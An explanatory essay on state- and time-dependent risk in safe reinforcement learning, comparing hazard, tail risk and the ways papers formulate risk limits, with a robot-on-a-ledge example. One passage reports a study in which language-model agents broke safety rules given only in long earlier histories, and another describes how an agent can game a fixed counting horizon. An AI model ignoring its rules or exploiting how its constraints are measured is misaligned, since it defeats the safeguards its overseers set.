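# State-dependent and time-dependent risk in safe reinforcement learning

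## What does it mean for risk to vary by state and by step?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors cause accidents, such as a broken robot or an overheated chemical plant. Safe reinforcement learning deals with such accidents. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, deployment or both.

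*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. Some papers use the word for variation in the reward, others for error states or a cost function. Below, risk means the probability of an accident. That probability usually varies from place to place and from moment to moment, and the level a designer is willing to allow can vary too.

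### A robot, a pit and a ledge

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An agent in some state chooses an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a pit in the middle. It can cross the pit on a narrow ledge ten squares long, or go round it on a wide margin of floor that slopes gently towards the drop. Its state is the square it stands on, and its actions are stepping to a neighbouring square and pausing. The unsafe set, meaning the states that count as accidents, consists of the squares at the bottom of the pit, and a run ends if the robot lands there. The robot cannot fall from flat floor. Each action, including a pause, carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall on the margin and a 1 in 100 chance on the ledge.

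The critical region is the set of states from which an accident is possible soon enough for a safety limit to restrict the choice of action. It includes the ledge and the last flat square before it, because a limit may forbid the next step. Papers draw this boundary differently. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues) calls a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that damage never follows, and critical if such a guarantee still exists but at least one available action would destroy it. By that standard, every ledge square is supercritical and the last flat square is critical. These definitions ignore how likely damage is, so a 1% chance of falling counts the same as a 90% chance. They therefore suit a plant with predictable dynamics better than a slippery ledge.

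### Hazard and survival

The hazard probability is the chance of entering the unsafe set $\mathcal{U}$ on the next step, given the state, the action, the step number and no accident so far:

$$h_t(s,a) = \Pr(S_{t+1} \in \mathcal{U} \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a,\ \text{no accident up to step } t).$$

The subscript $t$ means that the same action in the same place can become more dangerous later in the run. If the lights go out at step 60, the hazard on the ledge might rise from 0.01 to 0.05. A modeller could also include whether the lights are on in the state, and the hazard would then depend on the state alone. Whether a risk varies by step or by state therefore depends partly on how the modeller defines the state.

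To survive $T$ steps the robot has to survive the first, then the second given that it survived the first, and so on. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the probability of a whole run without an accident. For a fixed route it is

$$\Pr(\text{no accident in } T \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(1 - h_t(s_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

When the route is random, the same product holds if $h_t$ is averaged over the runs still going at step $t$. The restriction to surviving runs matters. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin at the ledge, crosses on heads and waits on flat floor on tails. The average hazard is 0.005 at the first ledge step but about 0.0048 at the tenth, because some of the crossing runs have ended in falls. The product is 0.952, halfway between certain survival and the 0.904 of a robot that always crosses.

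None of this requires the steps to be independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, use the same conditional hazard for language-model agents that use software tools over long series of tasks. They prove that if the hazard never drops below some $\epsilon > 0$ while the run is still safe, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Their theorem also shows that when the hazard shrinks, a violation is still certain eventually if the lower bounds on the hazard add up to infinity. For example, hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave a survival chance of $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ steps, which goes to zero. Hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on keep the survival chance above 1/2, so an endless run can stay safe with positive probability even though every step carries some risk, if that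 risk shrinks fast enough.

Two routes across the room each take 100 steps. The margin route has a hazard of 0.001 at every step. The ledge route has a hazard of 0.01 at each of ten critical steps and zero at the other ninety.

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905, \qquad 0.99^{10} \times 1^{90} \approx 0.904$$

The two survival chances differ by about four in ten thousand. In both cases the hazards add up to 0.1. When hazards are small, the survival chance depends almost entirely on their sum, however they are spread over the run.

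A uniform limit of 0.001 per step permits the margin route but forbids the ledge route, where the hazard at every step is ten times the limit. Raising the limit to 0.01 permits the ledge route, but it also permits a policy with a hazard of 0.01 at all 100 steps, which survives only 36.6% of the time. The basic case for varying the limit is that a single limit either excludes a route that is practically as safe as the permitted one or admits one that is far worse.

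### The hazard is a fact, the limit is a choice

The hazard on the ledge depends on its width and friction. The designer sets the risk limit, and lowering it does not change the hazard. Either can vary while the other stays fixed, and the literature has examples of both.

In *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams*, Huang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) train teams of drones for dangerous surroundings such as chemical leaks and wildfires. A hazard field gives each state a local intensity between 0 and 1, and the probability of losing a drone increases with that intensity. Risk therefore varies across the map, but the model imposes no safety constraint.

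Conversely, a safety requirement can change over time even when the system's dynamics do not. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021), the dynamics are fixed, but the designer may prescribe a time-varying safety margin, which is the distance to keep from the edge of the safe region. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formulation with a separate cost threshold for each time step, which a designer could impose even where the danger never changes.

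A common shortcut folds risk into the reward by attaching a large negative reward to accidents. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that the designer then does not know the probability of an accident. They also find it inappropriate to measure an explosion that may cost lives on the same scale as a chemical plant's yield. Instead, they have the user set a threshold $\omega$ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises reward among the policies whose accident probability stays below $\omega$.

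*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that hazard may be a joint property of the environment and the policy, rather than of the environment alone, since a policy that leads into dangerous states faces more danger. The definition above holds the state and action fixed, so $h_t(s,a)$ is the same under every policy. The average hazard a robot faces at step 40 still depends on its policy, because the policy affects where the robot is by then.

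### Hazard and tail risk

Hazard concerns the next step only. Tail risk is the chance of entering the unsafe set at any later time under a given policy $\pi$. Geibel and Wysotzki write it as

$$\rho^\pi(x) = \Pr(\exists i:\ x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x),$$

where $\Phi$ is their set of error states. Away from the unsafe set, the two quantities are linked step by step: tail risk equals the hazard now, plus the chance of surviving this step times the average tail risk of the state that follows.

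The hazard is zero on the last flat square before the ledge and 0.01 on every ledge square. For a policy that crosses the ledge, the tail risk is 0.096 on that flat square, 0.049 with five ledge squares to go, and 0.01 on the last ledge square. For a policy that turns back before the ledge and stays on flat floor, the tail risk on the same flat square is zero.

Geibel and Wysotzki show that a learner can treat tail risk as an ordinary value function. The learner receives a signal of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 at every other step. Because a run can receive the 1 only once, the expected undiscounted sum of these signals is the probability of an accident. Standard methods for estimating expected reward can therefore estimate risk too.

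A state can have a hazard of 0 and a tail risk of 1. Hans and colleagues built a simplified model of a gas turbine in which high fuel raises the output but also sets off a "humming" that can damage the machine. A transition counts as fatal if its reward falls below −1. In their equations, a state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 4 yields a high reward of about 2.7. The next step is harmless whichever action the controller picks, so the hazard is 0. The step after that is fatal whichever two actions it picks, even if it reduces fuel as much as possible, so the tail risk is 1.

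We can therefore infer little about a long run from a limit on hazard alone. Wang and colleagues point out that when a controller checks only the next instant, each instant carries a small probability of leaving the safe region, and these probabilities accumulate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) warns that constraints on individual states produce "myopic, unrecoverable policies" when feedback about disasters is sparse and late, and instead assesses the probability of staying safe over a future window.

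The chance of staying safe over many steps is the product of the chances at each step, so it shrinks as the number of steps grows. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) notes that this makes a fixed threshold harder to meet. A claim of "95% safe" therefore needs to specify the number of steps. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, for example, the chance of survival is 0.99 over ten steps, 0.905 over a hundred and 0.368 over a thousand.

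It also needs an assumption about what the agent does next. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a quantity between hazard and tail risk, the chance of entering an unsafe state within $m$ steps if the agent takes the least risky actions after the first. When $m$ is at least 2, this chance is 0.01 for stepping onto the ledge, because the robot could step straight back off. The tail risk is 0.096 under the policy that actually crosses. A designer who mistakes the first figure for the second will underestimate the danger of the crossing almost tenfold.

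### Why labels on states are not enough

Marking each state, or each action in a state, as safe or unsafe and blocking the unsafe ones does not always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a counterexample. It defines a policy as safe at level $\delta$ if an agent recalled partway through could still return to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. In a small MDP that begins in state S, the policy that plays action a twice and then alternates b and a is safe at level 0.8. The policy that plays a once and then repeats c forever ends up, with probability 1, in a sink state that the agent cannot leave. Both policies use action a in S and visit a state called B, so no label for that action or for B can be right for both policies.

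A policy's total risk depends on how many times it visits risky states, as the ledge example shows. A robot that crosses once spends ten steps on the ledge and survives with probability 0.904. A robot that paces up and down for 100 steps stands on the same squares and takes the same kinds of step, but survives with probability 0.366. If it paces forever, it will eventually fall. A rule that either blocks or opens the ledge treats both policies the same, so safety has to be judged for the whole policy.

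Labels are useful in some cases. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel accept a safe set drawn up by an expert when the state space is simple enough. Their example is a robot helicopter, for which experienced pilots can give ranges of position, velocity and tilt from which it would land safely if control were shut down. Such a label works because it guarantees what happens next under a known response, which a label on a square of the ledge does not.

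### Three meanings of time

"Time-dependent risk" can mean risk that varies with the step within a run, with calendar time, or with progress through training. A method built for one of these may not help with another.

Within a run, $t$ counts steps from the start, so if the lights fail at step 60, the hazard depends on $t$. For language-model agents, Shen and colleagues suggest that the length of the accumulated conversation can serve as $t$. In their tests, GPT-5.5 completed 12.4% of tasks while breaking a safety rule when the rule appeared only in a long earlier history, and 1.0% when the current task description repeated it. They compared matched tasks and did not track one hazard step by step. They say a growing history may modify the hazard, but is not an unconditional cause of failure.

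Risk can change with calendar time, from one episode to the next. If someone polishes the floor on Friday, every run that day is more slippery from its first step to its last. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such conditions as a context to forecast for each episode, and its guarantee accounts for both calendar time and steps within an episode. The agent keeps its required clearance from obstacles for $n$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha-nq$, where $\alpha$ bounds the chance that the forecast misses the episode's true context and $q$ bounds the chance that the predicted clearance is too optimistic at any one step. The bound subtracts $\alpha$ once per episode and $q$ once per step.

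During training, the agent's policy and estimates change even if the room stays the same. Accidents become rarer if the robot learns to avoid the ledge, even though the ledge is just as slippery. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) studies this period by adding to the state a record of how much of a run's safety allowance remains, which is similar to a risk budget. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use "exploration risk" to mean undesirable outcomes in parts of the environment that the agent has not explored well enough. It is the only one of their risk categories that changes, and the agent can eliminate it by learning enough about the environment.

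Moldovan and Abbeel show such a change in a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. Their explorer can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the squares next to it. At one point it rates a move to the south-east as unsafe because it has found no way back. After uncovering more of the map, it rates the same move as safe, although the heights have not changed.

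## How can a safety requirement be written so that it varies?

The simplest safety requirement is one number for every state and step. Geibel and Wysotzki use one such number, their threshold $\omega$, to bound the tail risk $\rho^\pi(x)$:

$$\rho^\pi(x)\le\omega\quad\text{for every }x\in X'.$$

The designer also chooses $X'$, the set of states in which the bound must hold. It can contain only the starting state, or every state in which the agent still has a choice to make. On the ledge, a robot in the middle of the ten squares has to take at least five risky steps to get off, so its tail risk is at least $1-0.99^5\approx0.049$. If $\omega=0.03$ and $X'$ contains only the starting square, a policy that stays on flat floor meets the requirement. If $X'$ contains every square, no policy meets it, because the risk in the middle of the ledge is always above 0.03, and the bound must hold there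 even if the robot never visits those squares.

A bound $\omega(x)$ that varies with the state removes the difficulty. Suppose it is 0.03 on the floor and 0.05 on the ledge. The robot still may not set out across the ledge, because the crossing carries a tail risk of 0.096. But a robot that is already in the middle is now allowed to leave by the nearer end.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires the constraint to hold again after every reachable history, whereas standard constraints apply only from the initial state. In its example, a robot arrives in a narrow passage near people. The controller should keep the future risk of collision acceptable from that new position, because a good average from the point of deployment is not enough. If "reachable" means reachable under the policy in use, the robot that stays on flat floor satisfies the constraint at $\omega=0.03$,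 because it never gets to the middle of the ledge.

Letting the bound vary with the step can also change the kind of risk it limits. Geibel and Wysotzki sketch this case in their conclusion, using a separate chance constraint for each step with its own threshold $\omega_t$. If each constraint concerns only the variables at its own step, the risk of a state depends only on the next signal, not the whole future, so the constraints limit one-step risk instead of tail risk. They call the change to their algorithm "not difficult" but did not carry it out. If the constraint for step $t$ also involves later steps, the learner needs several risk functions for each state.

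### One constant limit in practice

Their algorithm handles the constant $\omega$ by trading reward against risk. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$w\,V^\pi(x)-\rho^\pi(x),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected reward and $w\ge0$ a weight. The learner keeps two estimates for every action in every state, one of future reward and one of future risk, and updates both from the same experience. It begins with $w=0$, which yields the safest policy it can find and so reveals whether the limit is achievable. It then raises $w$ step by step until the risk in some state of $X'$ exceeds $\omega$. This is a heuristic search among stationary deterministic policies, and in some settings it can oscillate.

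In a small test on a grid, error states bordered 25 squares on two sides, and each action moved the agent in the wrong direction with probability 0.21. With a risk limit of $\omega=0.13$, the policy with the highest reward exceeded the limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at a weight of $w=0.64$, with a policy that kept the risk in all 25 squares below the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that a separate weight $w(x)$ for each state would find better policies. This would vary the trade-off between reward and risk from state to state but keep the limit constant.

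In their main experiment, the learner controls a feed tank above a distillation column for 16 steps. The outflow should stay near 0.8, where the column works best, and the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout the run with probability at least $p$, so $\omega=1-p$. The average inflow starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and recovers to 1.2, so the same outflow is much more dangerous at some steps than at others. The learner's state contains the step number and the tank level, so its behaviour can vary over the run even though the limit is fixed.

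They compared the result with that of an optimisation method Li and colleagues published in 2002. The figures are squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

| Method | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learner that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learner that fixes all outflows in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The first two rows are not a fair comparison, because the method of Li and colleagues fixes the outflows in advance. When the learner must do the same, it performs better than their method at $p=0.8$ but worse at $p=0.9$. At the stricter level, the learner's advantage therefore came from observing the tank. Its main strength is that it requires neither linear dynamics nor Gaussian inflows, which allowed Geibel and Wysotzki to apply it to a harder version of the problem that also limits the concentrations of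 two substances. The lowest risk it reached there was 0.062, so a designer who required a risk of at most 0.05 would have received no policy.

### Four kinds of limit on the ledge

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning replace the accident probability with a more general cost $c(s,a)$. An MDP with a limit on the expected total of such a cost is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets out seven kinds of constraint, of which four matter most for varying limits. For a run of $T$ steps, and leaving out discounting, they are:

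- **Expected total cost:** $\displaystyle \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le\xi$
- **Joint chance constraint:** $\Pr_\pi(s_t\in\mathcal{U}\text{ for some }t\le T)\le\xi$
- **Expected cost at each step:** $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)]\le\xi_t$ for every $t$
- **Almost-sure cost at each step:** $\Pr_\pi\bigl(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi_t\bigr)=1$ for every $t$

Only the two per-step forms have a threshold that can vary by step, and none has one that can vary by state. A designer can still make the limit depend on the state by building it into the cost, for example by dividing the hazard in each state by the level allowed there and limiting the ratio to 1.

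The table shows which policies each limit allows when the cost is the hazard. The robot in the fourth column crosses the ledge in one run out of ten and waits on flat floor in the other nine.

| Limit | Margin route | Ledge route | Ledge in one run of ten | Pacing on the ledge for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Joint chance at most 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
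| Expected hazard at each step at most 0.001 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Almost-sure hazard at each step at most 0.001 | yes | no | no | no |
| Almost-sure hazard at each step at most 0.01 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Almost-sure hazard at most 0.01 on steps 40–49 and 0 otherwise | no | on those steps only | on those steps only | no |

The first two rows agree because a fall ends the run. A robot crossing the ledge reaches each ledge square only if it survived the earlier ones, so its expected total is $0.01\,(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^9)\approx0.096$, which equals its chance of falling.

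The third row averages the hazard over runs. A robot that crosses in one run of ten has an average hazard of 0.001 at each ledge step and meets the requirement, although its hazard in that run is ten times the limit. The almost-sure form rules this out because it limits the hazard the robot actually faces.

Only the last row has a limit that varies over time, and the robot must be on schedule for it to work. Suppose somebody blocks the way and the robot reaches the ledge at step 43. At step 50 it still has three squares to go, but the limit has dropped to zero and every available action carries a hazard of 0.01, so the robot has no permitted move. The designer wanted to allow risk on the ledge but allowed it at certain times instead. A changing speed limit, which the survey gives as an application of the almost-sure form, has the same problem if the speed limit depends on the road but the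 schedule in the safety requirement depends only on time.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a limit on the mean cost of each step and measures violation by adding up the excesses, without letting steps below the limit offset them. In the ledge example, with a limit of 0.001 per step, each of the ten ledge steps exceeds the limit by 0.009, for a total violation of 0.09. The other ninety steps are each 0.001 below the limit, which also adds up to 0.09. A limit of 0.1 on the total lets these amounts cancel, so it is met despite the excesses on the ledge.

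Such a limit also rules out some actions that have no hazard themselves. The step from the last flat square onto the ledge has a hazard of zero, which meets the threshold of 0.001, but every action available on the ledge exceeds it. The paper therefore describes a "safe subgraph", which keeps an action only if it meets the threshold and leads only to states where the agent can go on meeting it. In the room with the pit, the subgraph ends at the last flat square.

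The strictest form of safety requirement allows no violations in any run. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses this form because a constraint averaged over starting states and runs can hold even when individual runs are unsafe. Its model assumes deterministic dynamics, so an agent can in principle tell which actions avoid every violation. On a slippery floor, the same requirement would rule out both the margin and the ledge, since either can end in a fall.

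### Is a limit on the total strict or lenient?

Papers disagree about whether a limit on total cost is stricter or looser than a joint chance constraint. Which one is stricter depends on the threshold. The difference between them appears when a run continues after a violation, as when the pit is only ankle-deep and the robot can climb out.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare two thresholds. One requires at least $1-\delta$ of the steps to be safe on average. With $\delta=0.1$ and 100 steps, the robot may spend ten steps in the pit in every run, which makes the chance of at least one violation 1. This is the lenient reading, and it explains their remark that a total-cost limit can allow violations in all runs.

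The other constraint requires the average share of safe steps to be at least $1-\delta/(T+1)$, where $T+1$ is the number of states in a run. The expected number of unsafe steps per run must then be at most $\delta$. This is stricter than the joint constraint, because the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the chance of at least one. For example, a robot that falls in 5% of runs and spends 20 unsafe steps getting up meets a joint limit of 0.1, but it averages one unsafe step per run, ten times what the stricter constraint allows.

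How much reward does the strict total give up? Let $P^\star$ be the best expected reward under the joint constraint and $\hat P^\star$ the best under the strict total. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\hat P^\star\le P^\star\le\hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

The multiplier $\hat\lambda^\star$ measures how much reward would be gained by slightly loosening the strict constraint. The loss is therefore small when loosening the constraint would add little reward or when $\delta$ is tiny. However, $\hat\lambda^\star$ itself depends on $\delta$ and may change as the requirement tightens. The theorem also assumes that the learner can represent every possible policy.

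Designers often accept the loss because totals are easier to compute with. A total is a sum of one term per step, but whether a run has been safe so far depends on its history. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) deals with this by adding a non-negative number to the state, which turns the problem into a CMDP on the augmented state. When an accident ends the run, as in the original pit, the state already records whether one has happened.

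### Turning a total into a limit for each step

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that the per-step forms are the more general ones. The argument uses a remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at the total allowance and falls as the agent incurs costs:

$$\eta_0=\xi,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

$\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. When it equals 1, $\eta_t$ is the allowance minus the costs incurred so far. When it is below 1, later costs count for less, and dividing by $\gamma_c$ converts the remaining allowance into the units of the next step.

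Costs are never negative, so a budget that has dropped below zero cannot recover. The total for a run therefore stays within $\xi$ exactly when each cost is no greater than the budget that remains when the agent incurs it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\iff c(s_t,a_t)\le\eta_t\ \text{ for every }t.$$

One theorem shows that the expected per-step form, with the threshold $\xi_t=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$, covers limits on expected total cost and on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A second shows that the almost-sure per-step form covers a limit on the total that must hold in every run, with $\xi_t=\eta_t$, and covers a constant per-step limit as a special case. A third shows that the expected per-step form, without discounting, can serve as a cautious substitute for the joint chance constraint. Its proof uses Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance of at least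 one accident by the sum of the chances at each step.

The equivalences are algebraically correct, but a designer could not use them to write down a schedule of thresholds beforehand, because the first threshold, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$, depends on the policy being constrained, and the second, $\eta_t$, depends on what has already happened in the run.

With a budget of 0.1 and no discounting, a robot that crosses the ledge in its first ten steps and survives has no budget left at step 10, while one on the margin route still has 0.09. A designer who used the first robot's remaining budget as the schedule for every robot would forbid the margin route from step 10 onwards. Using the second robot's remaining budget, $0.1-0.001t$, would be far worse. It would allow a robot to pace on the ledge for the first 91 steps, because the ledge's hazard of 0.01 per step stays within the threshold through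 step 90. Those hazards add up to 0.91, about nine times the budget.

No fixed schedule of thresholds solves the problem in general. Suppose the agent passes through two rooms, each with a free detour and a shortcut of cost 1, and its total budget is 1. It may take the shortcut in either room but not in both. A fixed schedule limits the cost in each room separately, so if it allows each shortcut on its own, it also allows both together. The survey defines one problem as transformable into another when the same policies satisfy both, and lists $\xi_t$ as a number for each step. Read strictly, these definitions make the two-room example a counterexample to the theorems, which hold only if the thresholds can depend on the policy or the history.

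*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recomputes a cost threshold $\tau_t$ while the agent runs, using the remaining budget, the remaining number of steps and information about the context. It then adjusts the proposed action so that its cost is at most $\tau_t$. The aim is to prevent isolated unsafe actions, which a policy can take even when it respects its budget on average.

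### When does the counting stop?

Every total and every joint probability also needs an end point. This is usually a fixed number of steps, which an agent can exploit. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the probability of an accident may not exceed 0.05. A robot could wait on flat floor and be on the ledge for only the last five steps. Its counted risk would be 0.049, which is within the limit, although the full crossing carries a risk of 0.096.

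Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, stop counting when the agent either reaches its goal or has an accident. They divide the states into a target set $E$, a forbidden set $U$ and the remaining states $H$. If $\tau_E$ and $\tau_U$ are the times at which the agent first reaches each set, the safety function is

$$S_\pi(i)=\Pr(\tau_U<\tau_E\mid X_0=i),$$

and a policy is $p$-safe in state $i$ if $S_\pi(i)\le p$. Despite its name, the safety function measures danger. It follows the same step-by-step rule as tail risk:

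$$S_\pi(i)=K_\pi(i)+\sum_{j\in H}p_{ij}(\pi)\,S_\pi(j),$$

where $K_\pi(i)$ is the hazard in state $i$ under the policy and $p_{ij}(\pi)$ the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$. If the far side of the pit is the target, $S_\pi$ for a robot that crosses the ledge equals its tail risk. A computer can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle, provided the policy does not keep the agent in $H$ forever. Waiting before the crossing no longer helps, because the count runs until the robot arrives or falls.

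Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, apply this definition to learning. They object to fixed horizons because an agent that meets its constraint over each horizon will still eventually reach an unsafe state. They write the safety function as the expected sum of one-step hazards up to the random stopping time, so $p$-safety is a limit on expected total cost, where the cost of each step is its hazard.

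Their version assumes that every policy finishes within some known number of steps. The room with the pit breaks this assumption because the robot can stay still on flat floor forever. A robot that does this has $S_\pi=0$ but never arrives, so the reward has to give it an incentive to move. The assumption suits tasks that end because of something outside the agent's control.

A third possibility is that the task never ends. A limit on undiscounted tail risk then rules out every policy whose hazard stays above some positive level, because an accident will eventually happen. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest discounting later accidents, which is equivalent to assuming that the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. They warn that this underestimates the actual risk. With $\gamma=0.9$, a robot on the first ledge square has a discounted risk of 0.057 but a 0.096 probability of falling.

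A constant limit $p$ can still penalise risk more heavily in some states than in others. When Wisniewski and Bujorianu minimise cost subject to $S_\pi(i)\le p$ in every state, they give each state its own multiplier, which sets the penalty for risk there. They prove that solving for these multipliers recovers the best achievable cost. In the later paper with Mazumdar, they are more cautious about such state-by-state methods. They note that the principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming relies, fails for constrained MDPs, and they instead use linear programming to look for a policy for one given starting state.

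Wisniewski and Bujorianu also propose a limit that varies with the state by construction. A policy is $q$-relatively safe if, in every state, its chance of an accident on the next step is at most $q$ times its chance of reaching the target on the next step:

$$K_\pi(i)\le q\,L_\pi(i).$$

An agent can check this condition from neighbouring states alone. With $q=p/(1-p)$, the condition guarantees $p$-safety. The converse is false, although the lemma in the paper reads as if it held, and the proof supports only the first direction. Crossing the ledge, for example, is $p$-safe for $p=0.1$, but on the first nine squares the robot cannot reach the far side in one step, so $L_\pi=0$ and the condition allows no hazard. Because the local limit depends only on the next step, it is easy to check but forbids most long crossings.

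Mazumdar and colleagues keep the overall limit $p$ fixed and let only the caution during exploration depend on the state. They define a proxy set of states that the agent must pass through before it can reach a forbidden one. The agent may explore freely outside this set and follows a safe baseline policy inside it. In the room, the proxy set would be the margin and the ledge.

### Counting safe stretches

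Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace single steps with overlapping stretches of $N+1$ consecutive states. A stretch counts only if every state in it is safe:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=N}^{T}\ \prod_{u=t-N}^{t}\mathbf{1}(s_u\text{ safe})\right]\ge T+1-N-\delta.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a safe state and 0 otherwise. Setting $N=0$ gives the strict limit on the total number of unsafe steps, and $N=T$ gives the joint chance constraint.

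For learning, this formula is a compromise between the two. Under the joint constraint, the safety signal depends on the whole run, so it is a noisy guide to which actions helped. A shorter stretch gives quicker and steadier feedback. But Chen and Paternain prove that any policy that satisfies the formula also satisfies the joint constraint, so the formula is no looser as a requirement.

An intermediate $N$ can be stricter than both $N=0$ and $N=T$. The threshold allows an average of $\delta$ unsafe stretches per run. With $N=5$, one unsafe state in the middle of a run makes six stretches unsafe. If a policy reaches at most one such state per run, it can do so in a fraction $\delta$ of runs under $N=0$ or $N=T$, but only in a fraction $\delta/6$ under $N=5$.

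The algorithm that Chen and Paternain tested does not enforce this threshold. It gives the learner a bonus for each safe stretch and raises or lowers the bonus according to whether whole runs are safe often enough. They tested it in six cases (three simulated tasks, each with either a ball or a car) over 200 steps, with a target of 95% safe runs. With $N=5$, it missed the target in every case, ending with 80% to 88% safe runs. With $N=0$, it ended with 56% to 89%. With $N=T$, the range was 61% to 97%, and it reached the target twice, both times with the car, but it earned much less reward. In the car's obstacle task, for example, $N=T$ earned a reward of 0.01 with 97% safe runs, while $N=5$ earned 1.69 with 88%.

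## How can one overall risk limit be divided among the steps?

A safety requirement is often a single number for a whole mission. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere of Mars, ground operators compared the probability of a safe landing with a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct the course. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) give this example in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* and argue that spacecraft should manage such risks on board. To do that, an agent must determine how much of the overall limit it may use at the current step.

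### Boole's inequality

Let $E_t$ be the event that the robot is in the unsafe set at step $t$. In any one run, count the steps at which this happens. The count is 0 if the run is safe and at least 1 if it contains an accident, so the average count over many runs is at least the fraction of runs with an accident. This is Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(E_1\cup E_2\cup\dots\cup E_T)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(E_t).$$

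Suppose the designer chooses limits $\epsilon_t$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the agent keeps $\Pr(E_t)\le\epsilon_t$ at every step. Then the chance of at least one accident in the run is at most $\epsilon$, whether or not the steps are independent. The same bound holds if the agent instead keeps the hazard at each step $t$ at or below $\epsilon_t$. The chance that the first accident happens at step $t$ is the chance of surviving until then times the average hazard at that step, so it is also at most $\epsilon_t$.

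The bound is conservative because the sum can count the same run more than once. If the pit is ankle-deep and a robot spends 20 steps in it, that run is counted 20 times. If the first accident ends the run, no run is counted twice, but the hazards still add up to more than the accident probability because only the surviving runs face the later steps. With a hazard of exactly 0.0005 at each of 100 steps, the hazards add up to 0.05 and the true accident probability is 0.0488. The gap is roughly half the square of the sum, so it is negligible for small limits but grows with the limit. With a hazard of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the hazards add up to 1, but the robot falls in only 63% of runs.

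A designer can lose much more by giving risk to steps that have no use for it.

### Taking risk where it pays

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain how to divide the risk limit using the example of a racing car. The driver wants to finish quickly but must keep the probability of crashing over the whole race to at most 0.1%. Keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere spreads the risk fairly evenly. A good driver stays further from the wall on the straights and cuts close at the corner, where taking a small risk saves the most time. Ono and Williams call the choice of the shares $\epsilon_t$ "risk allocation".

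Their algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, improves the shares in rounds:

1. Give every step the same share.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin, and find the best plan that stays outside the margins.
3. Where the plan does not touch the margin, the actual risk is below the share. Lower the share towards the actual risk.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the plan does touch the margin, and return to step 2.

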